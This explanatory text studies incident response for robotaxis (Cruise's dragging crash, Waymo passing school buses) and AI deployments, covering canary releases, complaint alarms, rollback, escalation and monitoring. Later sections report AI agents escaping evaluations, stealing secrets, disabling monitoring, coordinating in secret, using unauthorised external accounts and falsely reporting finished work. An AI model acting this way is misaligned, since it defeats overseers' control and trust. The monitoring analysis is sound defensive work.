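On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined Exponent's findings with those of a separate legal review.

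| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other vehicle could meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The other vehicle hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
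| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car pulled over because it had misclassified the impact. If it had classified the impact as frontal, it would have stayed where it was. Exponent also found a map error, which kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane, but identified no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense of a broken part.

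### What the Cruise fix covered

Cruise updated its collision-detection software and reported that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". The recall describes a wider class of event, in which a car hits a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of it, and Cruise had simulated comparable cases. The fix therefore went beyond that incident, but it changed only what the car did after a collision.

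Koopman points out several earlier weaknesses. The car accelerated towards a person in a crosswalk, did not treat a collision in the next lane as a danger, lost track of someone a few feet away and braked late. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane.

Varying the car's speed shows why the earlier stages matter. The table assumes firm braking on a dry road (0.8 times the acceleration of gravity) and a pedestrian 21.5 feet ahead.

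| Speed | Stopping distance once braking begins | Time available to react |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 9.4 feet | 0.55 seconds |
| 18.4 mph (actual) | 14.1 feet | 0.27 seconds |
| 25 mph (speed limit) | 26.1 feet | none |

The car took 0.53 seconds to send the command to brake. That would have been just fast enough at 15 mph, but at 25 mph even an instant reaction would have been too late. A car can pass the 25 mph version only by recognising the danger earlier and slowing down, and a test that starts at the moment of impact would not show this.

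The reconstruction may also be wrong. According to Cruise's recall report, the other vehicle threw the pedestrian onto the ground, but Koopman concludes from the investigators' evidence that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran over her. If Koopman is right, no simulation that places her on the ground before the impact would match what happened. Impacts are especially hard to reconstruct because the car's body blocks part of the lidar's view.

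Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under the car. It could wait for advice from a remote assistant. This rule would work even for collisions that nobody had simulated, but it would leave more cars blocking traffic, which San Francisco had already complained about.

The fix was never tested in road use, because Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet and later went out of business. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat of the incident to show that the rate had fallen below its own estimate. Its 950 driverless cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have taken between 10 months and almost nine years to cover that distance.

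The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. Engineers had more than 200 conflicts to study for every collision. NHTSA says the car took evasive action in all five but could not avoid the collision. If the October crash was one of the five, that account is too generous to the car, given Exponent's finding about the brakes.

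### The outside review of Cruise's response

Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined what the company had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

Remote assistants in Arizona, who were contractors, had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco first rated the event a minor collision and learned of the dragging only at 3:45 the next morning, when someone retrieved the data. As at OpenAI in 2026, the people closest to the system had information that the people managing the incident lacked.

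By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because two of its written crash reports also left out the dragging.

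Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the review omits General Motors' internal discussions and contains almost nothing about that company's dealings with Cruise.

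The scope also excluded safety engineering. METR's investigation of OpenAI had the opposite gap, covering the agents' behaviour but not the company's response. In both cases, the company and its investigators agreed on a scope that left out an important part of the incident.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American school buses extend a stop arm and flash red lights when children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses.

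Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a combination of old and new software. An older feature made the cars move if they were in the way of a bus or other priority vehicle. A new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, and leave. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a test of that feature alone might have missed the problem.

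| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| September 22 | Monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

By the time Waymo filed the recall, every affected car already had the new software. A software recall of this kind is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and doesn't require taking any car to a garage.

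Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. But WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a car that drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road". In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents documented by the district and asks whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

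The fix stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way over waiting for it. This should prevent any incident with that cause, whatever the street or the position of the bus. But a child is in the same danger when a car passes a stopped bus for another reason.

### Whether the behaviour recurred

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had cited at least three more incidents of Waymo cars passing buses after November 17, the day Waymo finished installing the fix.

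The best-documented later case had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

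The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. Simulating the driving software would not reveal the problem if the simulated assistant always answered correctly. To cover all failures of this kind, engineers would need to simulate an assistant who is wrong, late or unavailable. They could then test a safeguard, such as requiring a second opinion when the car's cameras detect a stop arm.

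Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reports the company's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. But a good average can hide a specific fault, and thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake.

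On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix.

This shows that the behaviour continued, but the fix may still have made it less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the actual weekly rates.

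Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is only mildly reassuring, because few school buses run in summer and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as in the first known case.

A later recall suggests that this class of faults may be wider still. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In both faults, the software let one driving goal override a more important one. Engineers could test for this by building scenes in which two goals conflict, which would mean covering 45 pairs if there were ten goals.

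### How language models differ

A developer of language models can copy much of this procedure, but the evidence is often harder to get. Waymo owns its cars and their records, whereas a chatbot's developer may have deleted the conversation or promised a business customer never to store it. School buses also have their own cameras, which recorded the January incident, but few chatbot failures leave a second, independent record.

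It is also easier to tell whether a car has failed than whether an answer flattered someone, which no instrument can measure. A school bus's stop arm was either out or not, and investigators can measure how far the car moved.

Road scenes vary enormously, but engineers can change a car's speed in small steps and usually expect similar results from similar speeds. Another difference is that small changes to a prompt have less predictable effects, as Angell and colleagues found with paraphrases.

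Chatbot failures are in one respect easier to replay than road incidents, because a chatbot's input is mostly text, which a developer can store and resubmit exactly without generating artificial camera images. With agents, the developer also has to simulate the tools and files they act on, so the advantage is smaller.

Driverless-car companies also answer to a regulator, NHTSA, which can demand a new or wider recall if a fix falls short. Federal rules require the companies to report certain crashes by set deadlines, and NHTSA discovered what was missing from Cruise's reports by watching the company's video. For most chatbot failures, the developer alone decides whether to publish anything. The recall system has gaps too, since the company writes its own recall report and NHTSA may keep the number of incidents secret.

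## Release stages, alarms and rollback

Tests built from past incidents run before a release and cannot protect users from a fault that no test covers. Developers limit this risk by releasing changes in stages and continuing to measure the system afterwards. They also decide in advance what will make them return to an older version or stop the system.

### What a canary release can detect

The number of requests that a canary release receives limits what it can detect. If a failure happens once in 100,000 requests, a canary of 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of containing even one:

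1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 300,000 requests. The table applies this to a product that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Canary | Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of traffic for one day | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% for one day | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% for three days | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
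| 10% for one day | 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Someone also has to notice the failure. If the developer relies on complaints and 1 in 20 affected users complains, 300,000 requests have only about a 14% chance of producing a complaint. A 95% chance would take 6 million requests.

A single failure can justify stopping a rollout if it is serious enough, such as an agent wiping a customer's database. For milder failures, the developer has to show that the new version fails more often than the old one. Detecting a rise from one to two failures per 100,000 requests takes about 2.4 million requests to each version, and a canary with 1% of the traffic would need more than three weeks to receive that many. Canaries are therefore much better at catching faults that affect a noticeable share of requests than rare ones.

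### Soak periods and gradual rollouts

A soak period is a set time during which a change runs at limited scale before wider release, so that slow faults can appear. Claude Code's caching bug affected a session only after it had been idle for an hour, so a 30-minute canary could not have revealed it, even with a million users. A day-long canary with a thousand users might have revealed it.

After the faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and broader evaluations for any change that could make Claude less capable. It did not say how long a soak period would last or what result would stop a rollout.

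The rule may also be too narrow. Anthropic expected the caching change to be harmless and considered the load-balancing change of August 2025 routine. Neither change would have had a soak period if engineers applied the rule only where they expected a trade-off. Applying it to every change would cover such cases but delay many harmless releases.

Anthropic also told its developers to restrict changes designed for one model to that model. Its April 2026 length limits, which it wrote for Opus 4.7, also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

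If ten overlapping gradual rollouts have each reached half of all users, up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) different combinations of changes can be in use. Complaints then seem inconsistent, as they did in Anthropic's two incidents, unless each one includes a record of which changes that user had.

### Testing the live servers

Evaluations can continue on the production systems after the rollout ends, as Anthropic promised in September 2025. How well they detect a fault depends on how many requests it affects.

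Suppose an evaluation runs 500 tasks an hour and Claude normally succeeds at 80% of them. A routing fault lowers the success rate to 60% on the requests it affects.

| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Tasks needed to detect the drop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 76.8% | about 1,300 | under 3 hours |
| 0.8% | 79.84% | about 490,000 | about 6 weeks |

These were the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in the worst hour and when the fault began. The evaluation would have quickly detected the fault at its worst but would have been nearly useless at the start. An engineer could have spotted the misrouting immediately from a log of which type of server handled each request, but only if they had thought to check.

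Companies that rent models can run similar tests. Salesforce, a business software company that uses models from several providers, automatically sends test queries to those models so it can detect failures before the providers report them. Such queries can easily detect an outage, but detecting a small drop in quality would take as many tasks as the table lists.

### Alarms on noisy counts

Complaints can reveal problems that no evaluation measures, but their number varies from day to day. If a product receives an average of 20 independent complaints a day, the count typically varies by about 4.5 (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 20). A fault that causes five extra complaints a day is then easy to miss on any one day.

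Over two weeks, the same fault causes 70 extra complaints. Without the fault, the expected total is 280, with a standard deviation of about 17, so the excess is more than four standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance. The excess becomes easier to distinguish from chance over time because it grows in proportion to the number of days, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

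The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to monitor industrial production, uses this fact without waiting for a fixed period to end:

1. Choose a reference value about halfway between the normal count and the count that should cause concern. For a rise from 20 to 25, this is 22.5.
2. Each day, subtract the reference value from the number of complaints and add the result to a running total.
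3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long quiet period cannot hide a new fault.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 20.

| Day | Complaints | Difference from 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 19 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 26 | +3.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 31 | +8.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 22 | −0.5 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 30 | +7.5 | 24.5 (alarm) |

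A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of a real fault. The next table gives approximate averages for a normal rate of 20 complaints a day.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 25 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 weeks | 4 days |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 8 days |
| 30 | 15 years | 12 days |

An alarm that counted each day's complaints separately and went off at 35 would have a similar rate of false alarms. It would take about 30 days on average to detect the same rise, compared with eight for the cumulative-sum test.

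Eight days is still a long time to leave a harmful fault in place. If one in 100 affected users complains, five extra complaints a day mean that the fault affects 500 users a day, or 4,000 by the time of the alarm. The test is therefore best for mild, persistent problems. A developer should not wait for a statistical signal after a credible report of serious harm.

Real complaints are not independent. A popular post about a fault can prompt hundreds of people to complain on the same day, including some the fault never affected. If this doubled the usual standard deviation, the 70 extra complaints would be only about two standard deviations above normal. Complaints also increase as a product gets more use, even if it hasn't gotten worse, so engineers should count complaints per million requests.

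Separate counts for each platform or version can make a local fault easier to see. If the platform with the fault normally produces only four of the 20 daily complaints, five extra complaints put its count 2.5 standard deviations above normal on the first day. But if 20 separate alarms each go off falsely once every 1.5 years, together they produce a false alarm about every four weeks.

### What a rollback can undo

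Rolling back a change takes time even after the decision is made. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. If the fault is in software on users' computers, it can persist until they install an update. For example, Anthropic fixed the caching bug in a new version of Claude Code, not by changing a setting on its servers.

A rollback also cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting a folder or sending an email. An agent that can take such actions therefore needs separate backups and a way to stop in the middle of a task.

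### Who may stop a system

Escalation rules specify who should receive an alert, how quickly, and who can act on it. The table shows a simple set of rules for a company that sells a coding agent.

| Severity | Example | Who hears about it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The agent deletes customers' files | On-call staff, at any hour | Anyone on call can stop the agent |
| Medium | The agent falsely reports finished work | The product team, the same day | The team's lead can order a rollback |
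| Low | Answers are slightly too long | The product team, in its weekly review | The team changes it in a normal release |

Rules also need a default for when staff can't tell whether an alert is real. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It was also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

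This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. The on-call staff who let the run continue on June 27 had found the agents' message board, so under the new rule they could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The company has since named unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger for escalation, though in August it was still deciding which response each severity level would require.

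The time limits could also have made a difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's timeline puts the theft of its 956 secrets at 14:43. With 30 minutes for notification and 30 for the decision, the pause would have come by about 13:03. But staff did not connect the alert to the ExploitGym evaluation until later, so at 13:03 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt all work of a given type, which would help in such cases.

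UK AISI responded faster to an incident of its own that month, in which an OpenAI model used real external accounts and services without permission during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Someone must also decide when it is safe to restart. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over its software store, and the agents escaped again. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter approach. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. It resumed most evaluation work about two months later. Publishing the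 conditions in advance makes it harder to restart just because a deadline is near.

### Stopping within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which covers all the company's research that involves running models, including training and evaluation. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too, so an agent that disabled it would also stop itself. This is useful because some of OpenAI's agents have managed to disable monitoring.

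The 35 seconds are a small part of the response time, since notification and the decision can take an hour. An automatic stop removes most of that delay. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stops a training job automatically when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This works because no model in such a job should have live internet access, so the software can stop the job without determining why the model went online.

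Customers do not all get the same protection. OpenAI monitors some of the requests that other companies' software sends to its models, but whether it can stop a misbehaving agent depends on how that software connects.

| Connection | Alerts | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI link requests in the same conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes, if the customer sets them up | No |
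| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Other safety checks still apply to the last group. A customer in the middle group needs its own staff or software to respond to alerts, because an alert does not stop the agent.

Stopping an AI system is also riskier in some products than in research. Pausing an experiment mostly wastes time, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records could leave some of them missing. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the agent finish its current step or by handing the task to a person.

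### False alarms and tired staff

A low threshold for pausing makes sense if false alarms are cheap. Suppose a pause costs £10,000 in lost computing time and a serious incident costs £10 million. If pausing prevents the incident, it is worthwhile when more than one alert in 1,000 is real.

But this calculation leaves out the effect of many false alarms on the people who receive them. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real problems, and staff correctly handle 95% of the real alerts. Together they stop 76% of problems. A more sensitive setting catches 95% of problems but produces ten times as many alerts, and the overworked staff handle only 60% of the real ones correctly. The share of problems stopped falls to 57%.

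OpenAI had few alerts to review in early 2026. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, or six or seven a day. Many came from deliberate tests, and there were no alerts at the highest level. The low count was little evidence about the company's other uses of agents, because its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than on the research work where the trouble began in May.

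Several stages of review can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers:

- probes that examine a model's internal activations
- a model that reviews its work
- an agent that investigates further
- an automated investigation before people respond

Suppose four filtering stages run in sequence and pass on 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the harmless sessions they receive. Out of 1 million harmless sessions, only ten reach a person as false alarms. But if each stage also misses 5% of the real problems it receives, and the stages' errors are independent, the four together miss about 19%.

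Monitoring also adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Developers can use old incidents to check what a monitor misses. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than was caught originally, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. It failed, but a similar attempt that succeeded could do more harm. A severity rating should therefore consider what the agent tried to do as well as the damage it caused.

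### How far to trust monitors that read reasoning

Many of the newest alarms depend on a model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The institute's pre-release tests of new models suggest that the problem is growing, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

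Other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors it already runs, but were not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

An alert from a reasoning monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of alerts is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. UK AISI therefore treats its monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound, even after checking the monitor against examples that people found by hand.

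Alarms that do not depend on an agent's reasoning remain necessary. Security tools raised OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 19 by detecting unusual activity on its systems, and UK AISI noticed its July incident because of unusual data transfers. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If an agent uses the password, staff have good reason to stop it regardless of its reasoning.
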